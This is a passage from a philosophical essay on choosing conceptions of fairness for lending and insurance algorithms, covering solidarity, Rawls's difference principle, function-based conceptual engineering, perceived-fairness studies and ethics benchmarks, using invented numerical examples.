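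*Better Together?* (2021) describes solidarity in this second way, as covering the misfortune of being at greater risk. Its example is someone who can only afford an older car, which is more likely to be a write-off after a crash. Actuarial fairness does not depend on whether people are responsible for their risk, so this driver pays more, just as a reckless one does.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that Baumann and Loi start from the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. This maxim doesn't settle the matter, just as it didn't for COMPAS, because people who should pay the same could be those with equal risk or those with equal need for cover, depending on which matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents two such intuitions. Benjamin Eva finds it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. But many people regard scanning everyone's bags at an airport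 as a model of fairness, although some passengers are much more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden.

Baumann and Loi assume at the outset that the insurance they discuss needs no risk or income solidarity, so they do not claim to have settled the issue. Given that assumption, they make a good case for sufficiency. An assessor who is unsure whether the assumption holds, for example in health insurance, cannot use their argument to justify the assumption. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that health insurers often charge a fixed premium for a given package of treatments, and suggest that the metric there should be how far premiums differ and whether everybody can afford them.

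Even where chance solidarity is the right conception, the test's result depends on which groups the assessor compares. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are in the high-risk group. A single premium of 700 then satisfies sufficiency between women and men, because both have average claims of 700. Separate premiums of 1,000 and 400 based on driving records also satisfy it. The assessor would have to compare careful and reckless drivers to find out whether the careful ones were subsidising the reckless ones.

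A single premium may also be hard to sustain. If a competitor offers low-risk drivers cover for 450, many will leave. Once half of them have gone, the average claim among the remaining drivers is 800, so the insurer has to raise its premium to 800, and more low-risk drivers leave. If they all leave, the high-risk drivers pay 1,000 and have gained nothing from the single premium. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and *Better Together?* gives it as one motive for charging people according to risk. It is a strong reason for a company in a competitive market but a weaker one for a government, which can make insurance compulsory or forbid insurers to use certain information.

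Governments and courts sometimes intervene. Baumann and Loi report that in 2012 the European Court of Justice banned insurers from using sex to set premiums. They add that premiums then rose for everyone, so such an intervention does not automatically help the people it is meant to protect.

### When Rawls favours a subsidy

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that the least advantaged may be better off with larger subsidies than chance solidarity allows. If so, the difference principle would recommend a different metric from sufficiency. That depends on who is least advantaged, which the insurer cannot tell from claims alone.

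Suppose that members of the high-risk group earn 20,000 a year and members of the low-risk group earn 30,000. With two premiums, a member of the poorer group has 19,000 left after paying for insurance. With one premium, they have 19,300, so the difference principle favours the subsidy. If the incomes are swapped, so that the high-risk drivers are rich people with fast cars, a member of the poorer group has 19,600 left with two premiums and 19,300 with one. The difference principle then favours charging according to risk. An assessor who assumed that Rawls always supports solidarity would get the second case wrong.

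In the first case, the difference principle doesn't justify stopping at a single premium either. If the high-risk group paid nothing and the low-risk group paid 1,400, the poorer group would have 20,000 left and the richer group 28,600, which is better still for the worst-off. Most people would hesitate to ask that of a car insurer, and the low-risk group would probably leave. A government could give poorer drivers the same help through taxes and benefits while insurers kept charging according to risk. This is another reason to apply Rawls's principles to a society's institutions taken together, and to be careful about deriving a single company's prices from them.

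### Can the choice of Rawls be defended?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp only hint at how the purpose of fairness could justify choosing Rawls's conception of it. Rawls argued that people would agree to his principles if they chose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp connect this agreement with the social harmony they want fairness to promote.

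It is better to start from the narrower purpose of giving applicants grounds to challenge a lender and giving the lender a way to answer. The answer should also work for applicants who did not do well out of the policy. One test is whether someone could accept it without knowing which applicant she would be. She might be in group B, with few savings to fall back on after a default, so she would want the policy to protect people in that position. This reasoning leads her close to the difference principle.

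The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil of ignorance would maximise average welfare, since she has the same chance of being anyone. Rawls thought the stakes were too high for such a gamble. The assessor in the invented lending case does not need to settle this dispute. The policy for group A is fixed, so whichever metric gives group B the highest total also gives the highest average overall. The dispute would matter if helping group B meant taking loans away from group A.

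However, the veil does not determine the value of c. Van Nood and Yeomans take up an objection from feminist and religious critics, who say that Rawls seems to assume a set of basic wants underneath people's different identities. Even if everyone did share the same wants, people might rank them differently. One applicant may fear debt above all, while another would risk it for the chance to start a business. For the first, c may be 3, and for the second, 0.3. If the person behind the veil does not know which of them she will be, she cannot use her own value of c. She could average people's values of c, but then she would be relying on evidence about their preferences as well as the thought experiment.

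A good payer in group B may also reject Rawls's answer. At c = 2, with refusals counted as harmless, the difference principle favours predictive parity, which turns away 220 of the group's 400 good payers. Equal error rates would turn away only 80. If one of the extra 140 asks why she was refused, the bank can say that lending to more people like her would have harmed her group as a whole. She may reply that she would have repaid, and that she had a 45 per cent chance of a loan while good payers in group A had an 80 per cent chance. The assessor turned to Rawls to give applicants grounds for challenge, and that purpose seems to count in her favour. It therefore supports giving weight to the worst-off group's welfare, but does not show that this welfare should override every other complaint.

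The argument from the veil works better in insurance, where it does not need the difference principle. Suppose someone does not know whether she will be in the high-risk or the low-risk group. With two premiums, she has an even chance of paying 1,000 or 400. With one premium, she is certain to pay 700, the average of the two. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the single premium. Baumann and Loi already use people's dislike of risk to explain why chance solidarity emerges, and the same motive supports risk solidarity when people do not know their own risk.

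Real drivers usually have some idea of their risk, and a careful driver can ask why she should reason as if she did not. The best reply is that much of what puts people at high risk, such as their age or an inherited illness, is not their doing. The reply fails where people choose their risk. Few careful drivers would agree to subsidise people who race on public roads, and making them do so might encourage more racing. The argument therefore supports sharing the risks that people cannot help, an arrangement between the two in the table.

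Other conceptions could serve the same purpose as Rawls's. Van Nood and Yeomans favour one from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. People in any cooperative arrangement give up some of what they want, and on this conception the arrangement is fair if each of them sees the concessions as about equal. In the insurance case, the high-risk group would like everyone to pay 700, and the low-risk group would like premiums of 1,000 and 400. If the insurer charges 850 and 550, each group pays 150 more than it wanted to. These concessions may still be unequal, because 150 means more to a poor driver than to a rich one. But each group could tell the other what it had given up, which is also a way to answer a challenge.

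## Why fit is hard to establish for normative concepts

Stating the purpose of fairness in lending still left the assessor with more than one conception that served it. This may be a peculiarity of lending, or it may be a general problem with concepts that bear on what people ought to do. To find out, it helps to set out the method's argument as three premises:

1. People can state what the concept of fairness is for without assuming any particular conception of fairness.
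2. People who disagree about what fairness requires can agree on what the concept is for.
3. People can rank conceptions of fairness by how well they serve that function.

If all three are true, people can choose the best conception without first agreeing about what is fair. Otherwise, the original disagreement may return in another form.

### Reasons that already appeal to fairness

Some statements of a concept's function contain the idea they are supposed to explain. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, for example, suggest that the concept of justice might have the normative function of correcting a society's biases "by emphasizing equality and fairness". Nobody could use this statement to choose a conception of fairness, because applying it already requires one.

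Rewording the statement doesn't always help, because the reasons behind it can be circular too. For example, Köhler and Veluwenkamp say that one reason for having a concept can be that it leads to fairer outcomes. That is a sensible reason for having a concept of consent, say. But if the concept is fairness itself, supporters of demographic parity and of predictive parity will each say that their own conception leads to fairer outcomes, and each will be right by their own standard.

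An assessor could try to avoid moral words. The statement "The concept of fairness helps applicants find errors in the bank's records" assumes nothing about what is fair. But it doesn't count against the conception of fairness in the invented town where lenders charged labourers more than merchants, since those lenders may have kept perfect records. A statement that rules out appeals to rank would exclude the town's conception, but it assumes a judgement about fairness. Statements that rule out more conceptions tend to assume more of what is in dispute.

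The best reply is that a statement can rely on some judgements about fairness without relying on the disputed ones. Supporters of all three metrics can agree that rank is no reason to charge someone more, write this into the statement, and then ask which metric satisfies it best. This is no more circular than using known distances to calibrate an instrument that will measure unknown ones. However, this reply supports a weaker premise than the original. The function now helps people extend an agreement they already have, but it is no help to someone who rejects the starting judgements, as the town's lenders would.

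Köhler and Veluwenkamp hold that people discover reasons for having a concept by the standard methods of normative inquiry. If so, conceptual engineering still requires moral argument about fairness, but directs it to the question of what reasons people have for having the concept, which may be easier to answer. Two people who cannot agree whether a bank's refusal was fair may still agree that refused applicants need a way to find out why.

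*Conceptual economics* (2026) raises a more general doubt. It argues that people keep concepts going by continually creating, reproducing, contesting and policing them, and that no one can design a concept from outside this activity. Anyone who writes a function statement for fairness is therefore taking part in the dispute over what fairness is. This is a good reason to distrust an assessor who presents the statement as a neutral finding. But it gives little reason to stop writing such statements, because participants can have good reasons for what they write, and a written statement is easier to criticise than an unspoken assumption.

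### Is fairness too general to have a function?

Fairness might also have too many functions for any one of them to guide a conceptual engineer. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, calls a concept generic if people use it in many different practices, or if it has no clearly delimited function. Either condition is enough, and both are matters of degree. One of his examples is control. In the design of self-driving cars, the concept helps people reduce risk and decide who is responsible for an accident. In democratic theory, it helps them judge how far citizens direct their government, so a definition that suited self-driving cars could be useless there.

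Van de Poel treats justice as a generic concept but does not classify fairness. By his test, fairness is also generic, because people use the concept in many settings and for many purposes. They apply it to sport, taxation, criminal trials and family chores, and they use the word to complain, to decide who goes first, to defend a punishment and to praise a referee.

He gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard or even impossible to engineer. They lack a clear function that could serve as a standard. They are also closely linked to other concepts, so a new concept of fairness would probably change what people mean by desert and discrimination. No engineer controls what everybody means by them. Finally, trying to redesign them is likely to start a quarrel about who has the authority to do so.

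Whether a concept has a clear function is partly a matter of definition, but wide use alone doesn't show that it lacks one. Builders, athletes and physicists all use the concept of a metre, and everyone knows what it is for. The different uses of fairness, however, do seem to differ in what they achieve.

An assessor can accept this and reply that they only need to engineer fairness in mortgage lending, not fairness in general. Van de Poel's own account of brain death supports the reply. After the invention of the mechanical ventilator in the 1950s, doctors could keep a patient's heart beating when the brain had stopped working, and it was unclear whether such a patient was alive. A committee at Harvard proposed the concept of brain death for a few purposes, such as deciding how to treat comatose patients and when surgeons could remove organs for transplant. Van de Poel thinks the proposal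 succeeded because the committee did not try to redefine life or death in general. Whether a patient is brain-dead matters a great deal morally, so a concept's moral importance doesn't by itself prevent people from engineering it.

Working with specific concepts also removes some apparent conflicts. Van de Poel points out that specific concepts can usually exist side by side, while conceptions of the same concept compete. If fairness in lending and fairness in insurance are two specific concepts, a regulator can use a different metric for each without contradiction. But the three metrics for the bank's mortgages compete within a single setting, and a more specific concept does not help the bank choose between them.

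It also has a drawback. Van de Poel thinks people need generic concepts partly because these concepts connect different practices, which helps people evaluate and improve those practices. A refused applicant who reads that the bank is fair will probably understand the word as she does at work and at home. If the bank means only that it meets its own definition, it gets praise for something it has not shown. Using a new term, as the Harvard committee did, would avoid this, but the applicant would still want to know whether the bank had treated her fairly.

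### When people disagree about the function

Suppose a housing charity, a consumer group and a bank's risk department each write down what fairness in lending is for. The charity says its purpose is to open credit to groups that banks have long turned away, which favours demographic parity. The consumer group says it is to protect good payers from mistaken refusals, which favours equal error rates. The risk department says it is to make an approval mean the same for every customer, which favours predictive parity. They now disagree about the function of fairness in the same way that they disagree about metrics. To decide which function the concept ought to have, they would need a standard, and they could disagree about that too.

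This regress is harmless if it reaches something all the parties accept. For example, they may all think that a lender should not ruin its customers. Shifting the debate to functions can also help, because people can check claims about effects. If demographic parity would push many of the charity's clients into default, the charity has a reason of its own to reconsider it. The parties may not find common ground this way, but they can only find out by trying.

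Van de Poel is less hopeful about generic concepts such as liberty. He thinks the dispute between Williams and Dworkin suggests that conceptual engineers may assume agreement where people should accept political disagreement. An assessor who announced that all three parties "really" wanted trust would run this risk, because he or she would be hiding what they were arguing about.

The differences may be greater between cultures. Kristy Claassen (2026), in *Decentering Disruption*, warns that people who overlook such differences can end up imposing Western concepts on other communities. In a village savings club where all members pay in each month and take turns receiving the whole sum, members may use the concept of fairness mainly to decide whose need comes first and to give those who have had their turn a reason to keep paying. A fairness metric designed for a bank's loans to strangers would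 not measure most of this.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp can accept differences that come from people's circumstances. They suggest that in a society with racial inequality, the most important function of concepts of race might be to help people end it, while a society without such inequality might have no important use for these concepts. But they do not think it is enough that people happen to care about different things. So the savings club and the bank can each have good reason to use its own concept of fairness, but the town's lenders cannot defend theirs by saying that people there have always liked it.

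This answer is attractive but hard for outsiders to apply, because they can easily confuse a difference in circumstances with a difference in values. Research on what people consider fair offers only limited help. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of automated decisions, with more than 25,000 observations, from a search in March 2021. Of these studies, 23 took place in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. The studies also mostly asked people how fair a decision was, not what they wanted from the idea of fairness, so they don't show whether people agree more readily about functions than about conceptions.

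### A rigged procedure that people trust

Even if everyone agreed on a function, a bad conception might serve it best. Suppose the function is to promote harmony and trust, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose. One bank sends refused applicants to an appeals panel. The panel's members listen patiently and explain the decision kindly, but they have secret orders never to overturn it. The bank's customers trust it and seldom complain. Another bank's panel overturns one refusal in five, and news of these mistakes makes its customers uneasy. If harmony and trust are all that count, the first bank's panel is better.

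Köhler and Veluwenkamp could answer that the bank with the secret orders breaks a moral constraint, because deceiving people is wrong however much trust it produces. That answer works for this case, but suppose the bank publishes the rule that its panel never overturns a refusal, and its customers expect so little of banks that they still trust it. The bank deceives nobody, but an applicant it wrongly refused still has no remedy. Many people would call this unfair, and a rule against deception doesn't explain why. One could count only deserved trust, but deciding when trust is deserved would again require a view about what lenders owe applicants.

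### What studies of perceived fairness can show

Researchers can at least investigate whether people trust a decision that meets a given standard. In most of the quantitative studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, people learned about an automated decision and then rated its fairness. Seven studies used a single question with a five- or seven-point scale. Sixteen adapted questionnaires designed for decisions made by people. The field had no validated scale for perceptions of automated decisions.

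The results do not consistently favour one metric. In an experiment about predicting crime and skin cancer, Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity best matched most people's choices. When Harrison and colleagues asked about criminal justice, people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. In two studies of loans, people thought it fairest to divide the money among candidates in proportion to their repayment rates, and less fair to divide it equally or give it all to the candidate most likely to repay. That preference does not match any of the bank's three metrics.

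The evidence about trust is mixed as well. Shin and colleagues found that perceived fairness increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations, but in one of the loan studies, Kasinidou and colleagues found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust. Trusting a recommended news story is also very different from trusting a bank with one's home. Both differ from the trust between members of a society that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp seem to have in mind.

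People can also find a decision fair for poor reasons. In two of the studies, they tended to rate an algorithm as fairer when its decision benefited them. Wang found in 2018 that people were more willing to accept discriminatory results from an algorithm than from a human. A bank might therefore make unequal refusals more acceptable to customers just by telling them that software had made the decisions.

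Other findings suggest that people's judgements respond to relevant facts. Lee and colleagues found that explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. Trust that survives a full explanation is therefore better evidence than trust that depends on ignorance. The bank with the rigged panel could tell a randomly chosen half of its applicants how often the panel overturns refusals, then compare their trust with that of the other half. Much lower trust among the informed applicants would show that trust had depended on ignorance. If their trust was no lower, the result would be harder to interpret, because people can learn to expect very little.

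Such studies still help an assessor predict how people will react. In a survey about university admissions, Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students who considered an automated system fair were less inclined to protest against it. But the town's labourers also seldom protested, so a lack of protest doesn't show that a system is fair.

### Comparing reasons of different kinds

The narrower function of giving applicants grounds to challenge a lender does not depend on trust in the same way. An assessor could read 200 past complaints and note which metric would support each of them. Suppose the result is as follows:

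| Complaint | Number | Metric that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank approves a smaller share of my group." | 90 | Demographic parity |
| "I would have repaid, and the bank refuses good payers in my group more often." | 70 | Equal error rates |
| "More of the borrowers it approves in my group end up in default." | 40 | Predictive parity |

Demographic parity supports the largest number of complaints. But if people can lose their homes when they default, the 40 complaints about defaults may matter most. If it is worse for a bank to misjudge someone than to lend to fewer people in a group, the 70 complaints from good payers may matter most. To choose a metric, the assessor has to decide which complaints matter most, which is very close to deciding what fairness requires.

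Köhler and Veluwenkamp's criterion requires people to weigh reasons of different kinds. They think it could withstand doubts about such comparisons, provided that people can generally deliberate in a principled way about which concepts to have. This seems reasonable. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and one near a sick parent has no unit in which to compare them, but can still give reasons for the choice and rule out offers that are plainly too poor. Similarly, if a conception of fairness supported only three of the 200 complaints and had no other advantage, people could reject it without knowing exactly how much each kind of reason counts. But when several conceptions each do well on something important, two careful assessors may rank them differently without either being mistaken.

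Conceptions may also tie, as the two ways of setting premiums did when judged only by the purpose of insurance. An assessor can then keep several versions of the concept in a report, but the bank still has to approve or refuse each applicant. Marchiori's affordances would not clearly break a tie among the three metrics, because a bank could satisfy each in ways that harm borrowers.

### The case against benchmarks of ethics

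If ranking conceptions is this difficult, scoring how ethical a system is should be harder still. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that it is impossible. A benchmark combines a set of test cases with a measure of performance so that researchers can compare systems on the same task. To score a system's moral decisions, researchers would need the morally correct answer in each case, so they would have to assume that there are moral truths and that people can know them.

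Philosophers dispute this assumption. Emotivists hold that someone who says "murder is wrong" is expressing an attitude, which cannot be true or false. Error theorists hold that all such claims are false because there are no objective moral values. LaCroix and Luccioni do not argue for either view, but they object that researchers who build ethics benchmarks take for granted that both are false.

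Asking the public does not supply the correct answers. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Scoring a car by how closely its choices matched the average response would measure its agreement with the players. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that anyone who uses this score as a measure of ethics is inferring what a car ought to do from what people say they would do. They add that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, because philosophers use them to expose tensions between theories and between people's intuitions.

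They also argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral truths, because no set of examples can include every rare situation a system might face. In an unfamiliar situation, a chess program may lose a game, but a self-driving car may kill someone.

These arguments are not equally strong. The dispute about moral truth shows that a benchmark of ethics rests on a contested assumption, but it does not show that building one is impossible. Rare cases are also a problem for tests of medical diagnosis, which people still find useful. The objection to relying on average opinion is stronger, and it applies equally to choosing a conception of fairness by survey.

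A fairness metric avoids most of these problems if the assessor does not claim too much for it. Whether a bank approves 80 per cent of good payers in one group and 45 per cent in another is a question of fact, whatever the nature of morality. The problems return when the assessor treats the gap as a measure of how fair the bank is. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people will then have to say which values they mean and whose they are. This is good advice for report writers, but it gives a refused applicant no reason to accept the bank's values. Köhler and Veluwenkamp try to provide such reasons. They assume that people can discover reasons for using a concept, and they accept that this assumption would be false if sceptics about normativity were right.

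### Looking beyond the decision

All three of the bank's metrics compare decisions at a single point in people's lives. Green argues that this is too narrow, giving the example of a risk score that predicts reoffending perfectly. Such a score would satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity. But if Black defendants reoffend at a higher rate than white defendants, as in the COMPAS data, judges who detained everyone labeled high-risk would also detain a larger share of Black defendants before trial. Detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so a court could satisfy both metrics and still make an existing injustice worse.

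Green proposes two kinds of reform. A relational response reduces disparities before the decision, for example by improving access to education and housing. A structural response reduces the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision. For example, courts could offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention. Several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they observed no increase in reoffending. Green would still use the usual metrics where group differences do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decisions do not worsen one.

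This creates a difficulty for the reply to van de Poel. Limiting the concept to one setting, such as mortgage lending, makes its function easier to state. But a concept that covers only a lender's decisions cannot include the schools and wages that affected its applicants' incomes. A broader concept could include them, but its function would be harder to state.

An assessor can still examine what happens after a decision without assessing a whole society. In the invented lending case, the harm of a default, c, was fixed at 2. Suppose the bank reduces it to 1.5 by giving borrowers more time to pay. If refusals do no harm, equal error rates then replaces predictive parity as the best of the three policies for group B. The group's total rises from 120 to 140, and the bank turns away 140 fewer good payers. Giving borrowers more time would probably cost the bank money, but it helps the group more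 than any choice among the three metrics could with c at 2.

Green's approach also relies on a conception of equality whose aim is to end social hierarchies. Someone who thinks fairness means judging every applicant by the same standard may reject that aim. Appealing to the function of fairness in lending cannot easily settle this dispute, because describing that function only in terms of the lender's decisions already favours the narrower view, while including social hierarchy in the description favours Green's.

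### How "planet" differs

The International Astronomical Union faced an easier problem in 2006, when it redefined "planet". Under its definition, a planet in our solar system orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition.

Astronomers' purpose in redefining "planet" was mainly scientific. They wanted a classification that would help them describe and explain the solar system, and they could state this purpose without assuming an answer about Pluto. They also had an organisation to make the decision, the International Astronomical Union, which van de Poel cites as an example of professionals whose position gives them some authority over a specific concept. Although many people were fond of Pluto, the new definition didn't cause anyone to lose a home or go to jail.

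Even so, the purpose did not determine a single definition. Some planetary scientists would rather count any sufficiently large, round body as a planet, because they care more about what a body is like than about its orbit. They and the Union's supporters disagree about which scientific generalisations matter most, so scientists too can face a choice between equally useful concepts. But they can use different definitions for different research, whereas the bank cannot approve an applicant under one definition of fairness and refuse her under another.

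Brain death lies between these cases. Like fairness, it affects how people treat one another, but the Harvard committee gave it a few clear purposes in one area of medicine. Fairness in mortgage lending is also quite specific, but people want the concept for conflicting purposes.

In the bank's case, the method can still eliminate some options, such as a definition that tracks only the bank's reputation or a measure that obscures a severe disadvantage because the affected group is small. If the parties have already accepted a conception such as the difference principle, evidence about defaults and refusals can narrow the choice of metric considerably.

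People can agree on everything the concept of fairness does in lending and insurance and still disagree about which of its effects matters most. The method does not settle how to weigh the complaint of an applicant who would have repaid a loan but was refused one against the interests of a borrower whom a loan would ruin. Nor does it settle how much careful drivers should pay towards other people's risks, or whether an assessor should judge only a lender's decisions or also the conditions that shaped its applicants' lives.

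## Who may decide, and what the assessment should record

When several conceptions of fairness in lending remain defensible after argument, somebody still has to choose one, and people who preferred another must live with the result. Philosophers disagree about what those people are owed.

### Reasons that each person can accept

On Queloz's account, a concept can have authority for some people and not for others, because people want different things and one group can sometimes get what it wants only if another loses out. Predictive parity may have authority for a loan officer who wants approved applicants to be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, but little for an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused. The two can disagree about which conception of fairness to use even if neither has misunderstood anything.

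Köhler and Veluwenkamp reconstruct the case for offering people reasons they can accept. Reasonable people disagree about values, and we are as likely to be wrong as they are. Without such reasons, we could only get them to adopt a concept by coercing or manipulating them.

Queloz also gives a political reason. Democracy needs the losers of a decision to consent to it, and their consent depends partly on what the winners can say to them. He thinks some concepts have authority for everyone because people's concerns conflict, which gives everyone reason to want concepts that help them acknowledge the conflict and negotiate. A bank could apply this by preferring a conception of fairness that lets it tell a good payer, "You have a real complaint, and this is why we still chose this policy."

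But the bank has one lending policy for everyone, so it can't give each applicant her own definition of fairness. Queloz accepts that people must balance concepts that suit them individually against the need to communicate and cooperate. In lending, cooperation will usually have to come first.

### Settling the choice by a procedure

Köhler and Veluwenkamp reply that political philosophers seldom require a government to justify each measure to everyone. A taxpayer may reject every argument for a particular tax, yet the government can still justify the way it makes tax law. They suggest that it may likewise be enough to justify the way concepts are chosen. They add that, on a prominent interpretation, justification is owed only to reasonable people, so someone with cruel values would have no veto.

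Other reasons still have value when a procedure is fair. If a family has agreed to vote on what to do at the weekend, it is still good to give the child who lost a reason to enjoy the outing besides "we voted". But Köhler and Veluwenkamp think there is a limit to how much this matters.

Relying on a procedure is a practical answer for a bank that will never persuade everyone. But Köhler and Veluwenkamp leave open which procedures would be good enough, and say that conceptual engineers need to do more work on this question. People who disagree about error rates may well agree that nobody should be the only judge in their own case, which would already rule out leaving the choice to the bank's management. Such agreement weakens the objection that choosing a fair procedure already requires a conception of fairness.

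Leaving the choice to experts has a different drawback. Experts can estimate how much a default harms a borrower, but their training gives them no special right to decide whose complaint matters most. In Z-Inspection, for example, a large, interdisciplinary group identifies the people whom an AI system affects, and their values, and then works through scenarios. One group used this method to assess a system that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp object that the method leaves it unclear what the experts should base their choice of metric on.

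The people who decide should also include some who are not customers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of navigation apps that tried to shorten each user's journey. The apps sent drivers through residential streets and lengthened the average journey. The residents had an interest in how the developers measured success, whether or not they used the apps.

Voting can fail too. Suppose a housing charity, a consumer group and the bank's risk department have one vote each, and rank the metrics as follows:

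| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Demographic parity | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |
| Consumer group | Equal error rates | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Risk department | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equal error rates |

The risk department might put equal error rates last because they are the hardest to check, since the bank would have to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If the three vote on two metrics at a time, demographic parity beats equal error rates by two votes to one, equal error rates beat predictive parity, and predictive parity beats demographic parity. Whichever metric the chair leaves out of the first vote will win the second, so the chair can produce any result by choosing the order. To prevent this, the bank should publish the voting rules before it knows how people will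 vote.

### Choosing a concept and getting people to use it

Köhler and Veluwenkamp returned to the subject in 2025 with *Conceptual ethics and the ethics of implementation: case for divorce?* (listed on PhilPeople). The question in the title is whether to separate the study of which concepts are best from the study of how people may get them adopted.

It makes sense to keep the questions apart, because a bank might choose an excellent conception of fairness and then mislead its staff into accepting it, or choose a bad one after consulting everybody. But the questions are partly connected, since a concept that nobody uses cannot serve its purpose. Köhler and Veluwenkamp's earlier paper lets engineers consider how many people would adopt a concept, and how far to depart from the best design to increase that number, as long as the concept's main function guides the work. Crisp, in *Towards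 an ethics of conceptual engineering*, connects the two questions more closely. He thinks that most reasons to engineer a concept come from its effects on people's well-being, and that reaching agreement should be a key aim.

Philosophers call the difficulty of getting people to adopt a concept the implementation problem. Cappelen stressed that we lack control over public words, but people also have to understand the new concept and remember to use it. According to *Conceptual Revision in Action* (Landes and Reuter 2025), the designed changes that did spread, such as the distinction between sex and gender and the term "post-traumatic stress disorder", came from outside the academic field of conceptual engineering. Landes and Reuter add that conceptual engineers have mostly just published their proposals in academic articles.

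The philosopher Céline Henne recommends starting from problems that people already have, keeping the new concept continuous with the way they reason with the old one, and enforcing it in practice with institutional support. *Conceptual economics* denies that anyone can design a concept from outside its use, and concludes that talk of an implementation problem misdescribes how concepts change. A bank's staff keep arguing about fair loans while the assessor drafts a definition, but the bank still has to train them in whatever definition it adopts.

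An assessor who defines "fair" for a single report avoids most of these difficulties, but people may not see the definition or may forget it. An applicant who reads "the system is fair" may conclude that the bank approves women and men at the same rate, or that it will correct mistakes in her file, although the assessor examined neither.

The safest remedy is to put the finding itself in the summary. The assessor could write, "Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the bank approves 56 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other." A reader who has never seen the assessment's definition of "fair" can understand this.

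### Experiments on changing people's concepts

Landes and Reuter tested how easily adults change a concept after reading an explanation. They chose "planet" and "dinosaur" because many people still count Pluto as a planet and do not know that scientists classify birds as dinosaurs.

In the first session, 730 people each read one of four explanations. Each concept had a text of about 200 words and a longer version with pictures. About an hour and a half to three days later, 560 of them took what looked like an unrelated survey. Landes and Reuter posted it from another account, changed its appearance and hid the important question among others. They excluded 12 people who guessed the purpose, and compared the remaining 548 with 361 people who had read no explanation.

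Each person in the second session did one of three tasks. Some sorted items into categories, for example by saying whether a seagull was a dinosaur. Others completed a sentence such as "Pluto is ...", and the rest listed three characteristics that came to mind.

All four explanations improved people's sorting. The other two tasks, meant to show what people think of by default, gave mixed results. People who had read about Pluto called it a planet about 20 percentage points less often. People who had read about dinosaurs described them as extinct about as often as the control group did. Only the longer explanation of "planet" had a statistically significant effect on all three tasks, although it did not do significantly better than the short one when Landes and Reuter compared them directly.

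A follow-up with 180 people suggested why "planet" was easier to change. Before reading anything, 49 per cent agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16 per cent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. People also rated Pluto as fairly similar to a typical planet (0.45 on a scale from −3 to 3) and eagles as unlike a typical dinosaur (−1.17). Landes and Reuter suggest that earlier exposure may have helped, so conceptual engineers may need to build up to a change gradually.

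The results have limits. Nearly a quarter of the people who read an explanation did not return, while the control group had only one survey to complete, so the two groups may have differed in diligence. Landes and Reuter acknowledge that the way people sorted examples may show only that they had learned a fact. They measured change over hours and days, and tested only scientific categories. Because they thought it would be unethical to use their position to spread concepts that did not benefit the participants, they chose concepts that experts endorse, but fairness in lending has no comparable body of experts.

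Still, the experiments give an assessor reason for caution. If the pattern also holds for fairness, readers could pass a quiz on the bank's definition and keep drawing the old conclusions from the word. A bank could test this by having borrowers read its report and asking them a week later, in a survey that seems unrelated, what they would expect of a "fair lender".

### The temptation to choose a flattering conception

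*Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* examines cases in which people have an interest in obstructing others' attempts to change a concept. They may dislike the consequences of the change, or they may benefit from the dispute itself.

Food labels are an example of the first kind. A Mississippi law stopped makers of plant-based food from using names such as "veggie burger", and a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to reserve "milk" for dairy products. Supporters said these restrictions would prevent confusion among consumers. Plant-based producers said the real aim was to protect farmers from competition. Similarly, an official who wants to use a forbidden method of interrogation has a reason to narrow the legal definition of "torture".

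People can also gain status by refusing to compromise over a word. Suppose someone says that by "socialism" he just means policies like Scandinavia's. An opponent who understands him may still reply that this isn't real socialism, because her allies will admire her for saying so. *Rational Conceptual Conflict* predicts more of this resistance over important concepts, since they tend to involve moral disagreement. Proposals about how to define fairness are therefore likely to meet it.

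In the invented lending case, the bank would earn 220 under predictive parity but only break even under equal error rates. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer predictive parity, regardless of how the metric affects applicants.

That doesn't show predictive parity is the wrong choice. It was also the best policy for the poorer group if a default did twice as much harm as a repaid loan did good, and if refusals did no harm. But the bank would profit from believing both. If it announces that it has adopted Rawls's conception and then overestimates the harm of defaults, it can reach the profitable metric by an argument that looks impartial. An assessor should therefore examine the estimates as closely as the choice of conception.

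*Rational Conceptual Conflict* recommends changing what people stand to gain or lose from conflict. It points out that when pairs of people easily coordinated their concepts in experiments, they often shared a task, such as finding a way through a maze, and neither could gain by refusing to cooperate. A regulator could reduce what a bank gains from conflict by penalising estimates that the bank had no good reason to believe. If the regulator checks one bank in four and always detects a bad estimate when it checks, the penalty must exceed 880 for the expected loss to outweigh a gain of 220 from a bad estimate. It would also help to have someone outside the bank estimate the harm, and to settle the conception before anyone sees how the system scores.

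### What EU law asks for

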